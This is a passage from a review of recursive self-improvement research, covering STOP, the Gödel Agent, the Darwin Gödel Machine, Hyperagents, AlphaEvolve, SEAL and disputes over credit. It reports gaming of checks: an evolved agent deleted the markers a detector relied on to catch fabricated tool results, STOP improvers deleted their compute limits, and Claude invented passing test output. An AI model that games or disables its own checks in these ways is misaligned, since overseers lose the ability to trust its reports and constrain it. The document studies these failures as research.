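Here *u* is a task's scoring function, *s* is its starting solution and *L* is the language model. In the first round, the original improver *I*₀ uses *L* to generate new versions of itself and tests each one on the practice tasks. If three versions average 0.60, 0.64 and 0.71, the third becomes *I*₁. In the second round, *I*₁ generates and tests the new versions, so from then on the improvement can be recursive.

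The main task was to learn a parity rule from examples, some of which were mislabeled. Each example was a string of ten bits, with a label for whether an unknown subset of its bits contained an odd number of 1s. Average accuracy on new examples rose over the rounds when the language model was OpenAI's GPT-4, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The same loop can therefore help or harm, depending on the model.

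GPT-4 proposed improvers based on well-known search methods, including genetic algorithms. One kept its three best solutions and counted whether its gains had come from exploring or from refining what it had. Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver from the parity task after four rounds and tried it on five other tasks:

| | Starting solution | Original improver | After four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
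| String puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Cutting a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity with reliable examples | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improver had therefore learned something general about improving code. But these scores measure how well it improves solutions to tasks, and Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver can get better at this without getting better at improving itself. A direct test would give the first and last improvers the same mediocre improver to work on and compare the results.

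Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the limits on computation into the improver's prompt, but later versions of the improver deleted them. The researchers then moved the limits into the scoring function, much as Lenat had put part of EURISKO's code out of the program's reach. They say STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

### The Gödel Agent

In STOP, a short fixed program still calls the improver each round. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, made this part editable too. Their agent can replace functions in its own memory while it runs, a technique known as monkey patching:

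πₜ₊₁, *Iₜ*₊₁ = *Iₜ*(πₜ, *Iₜ*, *rₜ*, *g*)

π is the code that solves the task, *I* is the code that makes improvements, *r* is the latest score, and *g* is a description of the goal. At the start, the agent can read its own code, test itself, rewrite its code, or continue to the next step. The main function calls itself at each step instead of running in a loop, so the next step uses the new code.

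The language model receives the score and chooses the next action, with no fixed rule for undoing a change that lowers the score. If new code causes an error, the next step includes the error message. The agent has more freedom than learners had under the success-story algorithm, but less protection from harmful changes.

The fairest comparison is with Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed program designs agents. The Gödel Agent used GPT-3.5 without outside information in these tests:

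| | Reading | School maths | General knowledge | Graduate science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step prompting | 64.2 | 28.0 | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Gödel Agent | 80.9 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 34.9 |

The Gödel Agent is clearly ahead only in school maths. On the other three tests, the differences are within or close to the margin of error, so making the improvement procedure editable had little effect. A version without restrictions scored much higher on all four tests, but that may be because it had extra resources.

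### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the Gödel machine's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but replaced its proofs with tests. They tested agents on programming because a higher maths score doesn't show that an agent has become better at editing code. They argued that a coding benchmark should measure both how well an agent works and how well it can improve itself, since rewriting an agent's code is itself a programming task.

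The first agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The editor could only overwrite whole files. The system then repeated five steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Give another model, OpenAI's o1, the log of a task that the parent failed, and ask for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make this change to a copy of its own code.
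4. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + children)

For example, an agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that scores 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose it.

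Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python software projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
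| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the first agent makes every change, so the improver stays fixed while the agents it produces continue to change. Most earlier experiments lacked this control. The full system scored 10 or 11 percentage points higher than the control, and on SWE-bench 51.3% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the control. This is good evidence that the agents had become better at modifying agents.

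The size of the effect is less certain. Polyglot scores came from 50 tasks, so a 10-point difference is only five tasks. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run with a frozen improver. The frozen version could have run longer on an equal budget, although its progress had already slowed.

Keeping an archive of earlier agents mattered even more than self-modification. Twice in the SWE-bench run, an agent scored lower than its parent but had descendants that outperformed every earlier agent. A system that kept only the latest agent could not return to an earlier one after a bad change, and it made little progress. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' earlier proof that selection must keep more than one individual.

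Many of the improvements were ones a human engineer might make, such as adding an editor that could replace a single passage, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. Some improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. But on Polyglot, where the agents had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, the evolved agent beat the first by little more than one point when run with either of two Claude models.

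When o1 diagnosed a failure, its prompt also included the benchmark's private tests for that task, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents' code and found no hard-coded answers. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the agents had not seen, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so most of the improvement was real.

### An agent that disabled its own test

Zhang and colleagues found clear cheating in a separate experiment. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a series of passing tests. The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations to find agents that prevented this.

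To detect fabricated tool use, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record of each real tool use. If the markers appeared in Claude's own text, it was imitating a tool. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, which left the detector with nothing to find. It had been instructed not to change the markers. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly because its ancestors had learned to delete invented results from Claude's text.

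EURISKO's H59 had similarly raised its own rating by interfering with the records. Zhang and colleagues hid the detection functions from the agents, and report that the agents cheated more often when they could see them. Hiding the functions did not stop the cheating entirely, because the evidence passed through code the agents could edit.

### Judging agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high benchmark scores as parents, on the assumption that they will have better descendants. Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's score is a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement. They judge that potential by the agent's "clade", a term from the biologist Julian Huxley for an ancestor and all its descendants.

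Suppose agent A solves 10 of 20 tasks, and its two children solve 4 each. Agent B solves 8 of the same 20, but its children solve 12 and 13. A has the better score, but its clade (A and its children) has solved 18 of 60 tasks, or 30%, while B's has solved 33, or 55%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore favour B. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine chooses by Thompson sampling, so a clade with few results is still sometimes chosen.

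Judging an agent by its descendants' scores is similar to how the success-story algorithm credits a change with the rewards that follow later changes. It deals with the delay in credit assignment but requires testing the descendants first. The scores still come from a coding benchmark, so they don't reflect gains that the benchmark misses.

In earlier systems, each edit typically responded to one agent's failure on one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead bases edits on comparisons between agents, inspired by Gregor Mendel's controlled crosses of plants. For example, if two agents are nearly identical but only one solves a task, the difference between them suggests which feature helped.

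Reported scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists several results:

| | Result on a subset of SWE-bench |
| --- | --- |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | 17% to 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20% to 50% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% |
| A 2026 system by Liu and colleagues | 78.3% |

These figures don't show which methods work better, because the systems used different language models and, in some cases, different tasks. A better model raises an agent's score even if the agent never edits its code.

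### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, improves programs that people give it but does not rewrite itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A user supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models propose changes, the evaluator runs the changed programs, and AlphaEvolve stores the best correct ones in a database and picks the next programs to change from there. To preserve variety, the database can keep separate populations of programs or the best program of each type.

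The improvements AlphaEvolve makes can benefit AlphaEvolve itself. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and the low-level routines that multiply matrices among AlphaEvolve's uses. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one such routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1%.

A training run of 100 days would therefore take 99. The AI system did speed up the development of its successor, but the gain is small, and we can infer little from it about *r*, the ratio of each gain to the one before it in Good's argument. To estimate *r*, Google would have to find out how much more a version of AlphaEvolve could save because of that extra day.

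Using AlphaEvolve also takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used it for mathematical discovery. The experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions, because they often noticed what they had left out only when they saw the results.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

The systems described above do not change the language model's weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, which trains a model to write "self-edits", training data for itself that sometimes comes with settings for training on it. An inner loop trains the model on a self-edit and tests the updated model. An outer loop then trains the original model to write more self-edits like the successful ones.

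Suppose the model has to remember a passage about a space mission. It might write several facts that follow from the passage, such as which country launched first. The inner loop trains the model on these statements, then tests it on questions without showing it the passage. If the answers improve, the self-edit earns a reward.

A model trained on passages alone answered 33.5% of questions about them correctly. After an outer loop improved its note-taking, training on the passages and its own notes raised this to 47.0%, higher than with notes written by GPT-4.1, a larger model.

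In a second test, the model chose settings such as the learning rate and how to turn a few example puzzles into more training data. Its self-edits led to the correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the outer loop had trained it. The test was small, with eight puzzles and five self-edits for each, so these percentages correspond to 29 and 8 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings.

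SEAL is meta-learning with a fixed outer loop. A self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, but SEAL's self-edits can contain only data and a few settings. During training, SEAL also discards the weights that result from each self-edit and keeps only the improved ability to write self-edits. Schmidhuber had objected to a similar limitation in his 1993 network.

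In principle, a coding agent could rewrite the program that trains its own language model. Zhang and colleagues considered this for the Darwin Gödel Machine but left it for future work because training a large model is expensive.

### Hyperagents and other editable improvers

The Darwin Gödel Machine had another fixed part, a prompt written for coding agents that told o1 how to diagnose failures. An agent for writing poetry could get better at poetry without getting better at changing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore combined a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes the code, into a single program that the meta agent can edit. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code.

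The researchers tested this on predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and on designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot:

| Median of five runs | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with prompts rewritten by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |

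Hyperagents did significantly better than the frozen version and the original Darwin Gödel Machine, but not significantly better than the version whose prompts a human engineer had adapted. An editable meta agent therefore achieved roughly what the engineer had. On coding, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The scores of zero exaggerate the differences somewhat, because the first agent failed at paper decisions only by giving its answers in the wrong format.

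Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. They froze meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, then gave each one 50 attempts to build an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad maths problems, an unfamiliar task. The original meta agent got the same number of attempts.

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
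| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. This kind of comparison between early and late improvers was missing for AutoDoG and for Kirsch and Schmidhuber's networks. The result is the strongest evidence here that a self-modifying system became better at producing improvements, and that this ability transferred to a new kind of task. Among other things, the meta agents had written code to track scores and store notes. According to one note, an earlier version was too harsh on papers and a later change had overcorrected.

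The advantage was mainly a head start. When both kinds of meta agent could keep modifying themselves for 200 iterations, those that began with the evolved code reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiments also counted iterations rather than computation, and evolved agents could make more calls to the language model per iteration.

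Zhang and colleagues then let hyperagents change how the system chose parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the hyperagents soon wrote versions of UCB, a standard method for bandit problems. The average score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-designed rule. None of these differences was significant.

Other systems from 2026 make different parts of the procedure adaptable:

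- MetaSkill-Evolve has a fast loop that improves an agent's skills and a slow loop that improves the skill governing the fast loop, as *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes.
- The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent, according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026). The reviewer gives feedback before the full benchmark test.
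- Dream-RSI replays records of past searches to improve how it explores, but leaves the coding agent unchanged, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026).
- AIDE² rewrites itself but keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, as *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* notes.

An adaptable reviewer brings back an old danger, since an agent and its reviewer could come to agree on bad work. The full benchmark test limits this risk in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. The table compares the main systems:

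| | What can change | What decides | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STOP | The improver | Average score on practice tasks | The language model and the scoring |
| Gödel Agent | The task code and the code that edits it | The language model, guided by scores | The language model and the scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Coding scores and the ability to edit code | The models, diagnosis prompt, benchmark and choice of parents |
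| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The scores of an agent's clade | The benchmark and the selection rule |
| AlphaEvolve | The user's program | The user's evaluator | AlphaEvolve's own search |
| SEAL | The model's weights | Accuracy after training on a self-edit | The training methods and the form of self-edits |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Scores on practice tasks | The language model, tasks, evaluator and, in most runs, choice of parents |

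### AI research by AI at the laboratories

An AI laboratory can extend the same kind of loop to the language model itself by using its current model to help build the next one. AlphaEvolve's faster training routine is one example. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes another, in which AlphaEvolve took over part of a Google safety research project on probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect misuse.

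The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a simple probe, and it designed better ones that closed about half of the gap in error between the simple probe and the best possible performance. The paper's main comparisons include two of AlphaEvolve's designs alongside probes designed by people.

AlphaEvolve automated the invention of probe designs, and much of the researchers' remaining work was making sure that higher scores reflected better probes. They designed the test environment, did a small run, and checked the new probes on data that AlphaEvolve had not optimised for. When the probes did worse there, they looked for the reason, then started a larger run and fixed the parts that had become too slow.

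Both examples show AI contributing to AI development, but neither shows whether one contribution makes the next easier. A laboratory could measure this by giving two generations of its models the same research problem and amount of computation, then comparing how much each improves a third model. Saving time on one step may also do little to speed up the whole project. If designing a probe takes a tenth of a project's time, automating it completely makes the project only 11% faster.

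Researchers who build self-editing agents differ on how close these agents are to accelerating progress. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the Darwin Gödel Machine had brought them "one step closer to self-accelerating, self-improving AI systems". *Hyperagents*, a paper with the same lead author, has stronger evidence but is more cautious. It states that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", and reports that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. In the terms of Good's argument, *r* was below 1 in those experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may have caused the plateau, and that systems which also generate new tasks might keep improving for longer.

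*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* objects more broadly that higher benchmark scores alone don't establish safety, generality or improvement on other kinds of tasks. The transfer to maths grading partly answers the point about generality, but every grading case has a known answer to score against, which much of AI research lacks.

Researchers also disagree about whether improving scaffolds will matter much as language models advance. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper acknowledges that newer models need simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, which could make some of its agents' discoveries redundant. It argues that harder tasks will still require external memory, specialised tools and parallel work. If newer models make most scaffold improvements unnecessary, any lasting acceleration will have to come from AI that improves how the models are trained.

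## Who influenced whom, and the dispute over credit

Several recent coding agents are named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but a shared name is weak evidence of influence. Researchers may cite old work because they built on it, or because they need a reference for a familiar idea. They can also reinvent a method without having read the earlier work. One way to distinguish these cases is to compare what researchers say they took from earlier work with the features their methods share with it.

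### What later researchers took

Of the early work, the 2001 research by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell most clearly influenced modern meta-learning. Their networks learned new tasks while their weights stayed fixed. Wang and colleagues at DeepMind extended this approach from supervised learning to reinforcement learning, Duan and colleagues name it among the inspirations for RL², and Andrychowicz and colleagues built their learned optimiser on it. All three groups kept the 2001 design and mainly changed the network's inputs and what it controls.

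Schmidhuber did not co-write the 2001 papers, although they used the LSTM that he and Hochreiter had invented. The idea of learning with fixed weights also has a source outside his group, in Conwell and N. E. Cotter's 1990 paper "Fixed-weight networks can learn". Duan and colleagues trace another part of RL² to control engineering. In 1960 A. A. Feldbaum described "dual control", the problem of steering a system while finding out how it responds, which an RL² agent also faces in a new maze.

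None of the three groups took a mechanism from Schmidhuber's research on self-improvement. Duan and colleagues cite none of his papers. Wang and colleagues write that Schmidhuber's group appears to have introduced the term "meta-RL" in 1996, and apologise for reusing it in a different sense. Andrychowicz and colleagues call his self-modifying networks of 1992 and 1993 "perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning", but add that this generality makes the learning rules very hard to train.

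MAML looks like a partial rediscovery of Schmidhuber's earlier work. Finn and colleagues cite his thesis for the general problem of meta-learning and his 1992 paper as an example of learned updates, which MAML doesn't use. Their account of related work omits his 1993 network, which used gradient descent to train its initial weights in much the same way as MAML. They cite papers from 2000, 2015 and 2017 for learned initial weights. *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019) also cites the thesis only for the general idea of learning to learn, then uses MAML.

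Zhang and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as an attempt to realise the "long-held dream" of a Gödel machine, but they gave up the Gödel machine's defining mechanism, proof. They took the idea of an archive of agents from research on open-endedness, the study of systems that keep producing novel and interesting things. The success-story algorithm is a closer precedent for judging self-modifications by measured results, yet they don't mention it in their related-work section. The resemblance is only partial, because the archive can also keep agents that score lower than their parents.

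The origins of DiscoRL are harder to trace. Its abstract, which Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* reproduces, refers to "decades of interest" in discovering such algorithms but names nobody. Oh and colleagues mention only "prior attempts" in the abstract of their 2020 paper on DiscoRL's forerunner, the Learned Policy Gradient. The closest earlier method from Schmidhuber's group is MetaGenRL, from 2019, which Kirsch puts in the same category as the Learned Policy Gradient.

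| | Main source of the mechanism | Taken from Schmidhuber's research on self-improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RL² (2016) | The 2001 networks | Nothing cited |
| DeepMind's meta-RL (2016) | The 2001 networks | A term |
| LSTM optimiser (2016) | The 2001 networks | A precedent |
| MAML (2017) | Gradient descent through a gradient step | A precedent |
| Self-referential matrix (2022) | The networks of 1991 and 1993 | The mechanism |
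| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Coding agents, benchmarks and an archive | A name and an ideal |

### The people who carried the ideas

The table shows only one clear case of a later system inheriting an earlier mechanism, and it comes from Schmidhuber's own group, where Irie, Schlag and others rebuilt the self-modifying network. Elsewhere, his former students often brought the ideas with them. Hochreiter had written his 1991 diploma thesis under Schmidhuber. Daan Wierstra, who trained in the group, moved to DeepMind and co-wrote a 2016 paper on networks with external memory that both Duan's and Wang's teams cite. Tom Schaul, a co-author of the LSTM optimiser paper, had written an encyclopedia article on metalearning with Schmidhuber in 2010, which may be why the optimiser paper describes the early work so fully.

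Kirsch links the group to several of the newer projects. He worked on in-context learning with Luke Metz and James Harrison, who also built VeLO. His thesis committee included David Silver, a co-author of DiscoRL, and Jeff Clune, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. Kirsch also gave the success-story criterion a new use. In reinforcement learning, he treats learning as a rise in reward over time and meta-learning as an acceleration of that rise, citing the 1997 paper by Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering.

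Schmidhuber returned to the subject as a co-author of the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper. In it, his group adopted a system that Clune's group had built and named after his design.

### Schmidhuber's claim and his definition

In his January 2017 slides, *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber called his thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". He described Good's remarks on the intelligence explosion as informal and contrasted them with his own concrete algorithms of 1987, 1993, 1994 and 2003.

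The claim is strongest for meta-evolution, the thesis's hierarchy of program pools. It specified what the system would change and how to reward each level, which Good had not done. But "concrete" describes only the design, since Schmidhuber wrote at the time that the thesis's results showed no concrete case of self-reference. Of the four algorithms on his list, only the one from 1994 soon led to substantial experiments with a self-modifying system.

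The claim also depends on what counts as meta-learning. In his 2020 history, Schmidhuber excludes transfer from one set of data to another, as well as the tuning of settings such as mutation rates. "True metalearning", in his account, has to meet three conditions:

- The initial learning algorithm is a program in a universal language, which can be a recurrent network.
- The program can modify itself in any computable way.
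- A surrounding procedure lets only useful modifications survive.

The 2017 slides described "true" learning to learn as more than transfer or tuning, and used "radical" for learning to learn that met the full set of conditions. By 2020, "true" learning to learn had to meet all of those conditions, a change that makes his own group's work more central to the field's history.

Schmidhuber doesn't apply the strict definition consistently. The same 2020 article presents the 2001 LSTM and MetaGenRL as meta-learning, although neither can rewrite the outer loop that trains it. Kirsch, his doctoral student, also counts MAML as meta-learning, although it learns only a model's initial parameters. The strict definition is useful for separating recursive self-improvement from other kinds of meta-learning, but it excludes most of what researchers now call meta-learning.

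Schmidhuber's claims about deep learning as a whole have drawn sharper criticism. In 2016 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, told *The New York Times* that Schmidhuber kept claiming credit he didn't deserve. Schmidhuber replied that LeCun had given no examples. Others think the field has undervalued Schmidhuber's work partly because of his confrontational manner. The exchange settles little about meta-learning, where Andrychowicz and colleagues acknowledge his early designs, but they and other groups took their methods mostly from the 2001 papers.

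### Psychology

Experiments on learning to learn began long before 1987. In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow reported on monkeys that had to choose between two objects, one of which covered a morsel of food. The food stayed with the same object for a fixed number of trials, whether that object was on the left or the right. Harlow then brought in two new objects. After a lot of practice, a monkey still had to guess on the first trial with a new pair, but it chose correctly from the second trial on. Harlow called this the formation of "learning sets".

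Wang and colleagues recreated Harlow's task for a network, using pairs of photographs on a simulated screen. The trained network also chose correctly from the second trial on, even with photographs it had never seen. Even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached the top level of performance. Harlow influenced their choice of task. He had shown that animals learn to learn, but his experiment supplied no algorithm for a machine.

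*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists Harlow's result among the findings this type of network can explain. Wang and colleagues had proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex works in a similar way, so machine learning has in turn influenced the study of animals.

Two papers on learned optimisers, *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent* (2016) and *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017), cite both Schmidhuber's thesis and "Reminiscence and rote learning", a psychological study from 1937. Donald Maudsley had already used the word "meta-learning" in education in 1979, for the process by which people become aware of their learning habits and take control of them.

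### Symbolic AI and other neural networks

EURISKO has the strongest competing claim to be the first concrete design for recursive self-improvement, because it was a running program that could change its own rules for making changes. Schmidhuber objected that it depended on Lenat's judgment. But if poor credit assignment disqualifies EURISKO, it also weakens the claim for the one-level design in Schmidhuber's thesis, which he later said had the same problem.

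Ren and colleagues go back further, to John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s. Von Neumann separated the mechanism that builds a machine from the description it follows, so copying the description with changes can produce a different successor. A self-improving system also needs a way to keep the better successors.

Bengio's group has a better claim than Schmidhuber to credit for learning rules trained by gradient descent. In 1990, before Schmidhuber's papers on fast weights, the group proposed a rule with adjustable parameters that gradient descent could train. Schmidhuber points to one of his own reports from 1990, where he wrote that a network that predicts how another network's weights will change "comes close to the notion of learning how to learn". But he was noting a connection there, not proposing such a rule.

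Several groups developed similar ideas within a few years, which makes it hard to name a single founder. D. K. Naik and R. Mammone published "Meta-neural networks that learn by learning" in 1992, and in 2000 Runarsson and Jonsson replaced Bengio's simple formula with a neural network.

### Thrun and Pratt's "Learning to Learn"

Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt brought much of this research together in a 1998 volume, "Learning to Learn". It covered transfer between networks and the training of one network on several tasks, and it included a chapter by Schmidhuber, Zhao and Nicol Schraudolph on self-modifying policies. Finn's, Wang's and Andrychowicz's teams cite the book for the general idea of meta-learning.

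Wang and colleagues also take their definition of meta-learning from it. A learner that meets a series of related tasks is meta-learning if, on average, it improves faster on each new task than on earlier ones. Suppose a robot needs 100 attempts to master its first maze, 60 for the second and 30 for the third. This counts as meta-learning whatever the cause, whereas Schmidhuber's definition also requires that the robot's program has rewritten the way it learns.

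Harlow's monkeys and MAML fit the definition based on results, but nobody has shown that they meet Schmidhuber's conditions. The 1987 thesis describes the kind of program those conditions require, but does not show that the program learned later tasks faster. The history can therefore begin with Harlow's psychology experiments or with the thesis, depending on whether the definition is based on results or mechanisms.

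### How the surveys tell the story

Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, organize the history by mechanism in their July 2026 survey. They begin with the method of least squares around 1800, treat Good as a visionary without an algorithm, and date work on concrete self-improvement algorithms to Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis. They describe his later designs in detail, but give Bengio's learning rule and Thrun and Pratt's work about a sentence each, and leave Harlow out of their historical section. In a table comparing their survey with three others, they give only their own the top rating for "historical roots".

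Ren and colleagues' account is useful because many recent papers skip the 1990s, but it is generous to the early systems. They write that researchers "successfully demonstrated" networks that program other networks, and then present the 1993 design as the next advance without noting that it came with no experiments. They describe the thesis as introducing mechanisms by which a system generates and evaluates modified descendants of itself. That description fits the coding agents of 2025 better than the thesis's pools of programs that edit one another.

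Writers outside the group usually start the history later or give the early work a smaller role. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) credits recurrent meta-learners to Duan's and Wang's teams, although both teams had acknowledged the 2001 research. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* presents the field's history as a path towards DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. In its account of open-ended systems, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes the Gödel machine of 2003 as the first fully self-referential program that rewrites its own code, then turns to language models.

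The disagreement is clearest in how people classify the thesis. Zhang and colleagues group it with Good's essay and the Gödel machine as "theoretical and conceptual", whereas Ren and colleagues date the first concrete algorithms to it. Both descriptions are defensible because the thesis contained a design and some code, but no system that got better at improving itself.

### Seed AI and the study of consequences

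A separate tradition grew out of Good's argument and dealt mostly with what self-improving machines would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the paper on the Löbian obstacle, helped found the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, in 2000. Around that time he began writing about a "seed AI", a system that starts out less capable than a person but understands its own design well enough to keep improving it. He discussed how its mind might be organised, but did not build one. He also wanted to know how fast such a system might advance and whether it would keep its original goals.

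The two traditions were in contact by 2007, when Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber both had chapters in the book *Artificial General Intelligence*. Schmidhuber's chapter was on the Gödel machine, which can replace its own goal and so directly raises Yudkowsky's question. By 2014 MIRI had interviewed Steunebrink about building the machine, and Fallenstein and Soares had analysed whether its proofs could work.

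Citations in the other direction are easiest to find in later work. Schmidhuber cited Good in slides from 2017, which are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In 2026 Ren and colleagues cited MIRI's research on logical inductors and on "reflective oracles", a way for programs to reason about programs that call themselves. They also cited work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring on agents that might tamper with their own rewards.

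Most of what passed between the traditions was theory about self-reference, and there is little sign that any learning algorithm came from the idea of a seed AI. Ren and colleagues' historical section and Zhang and colleagues' account of related work both cite Good but not Yudkowsky.
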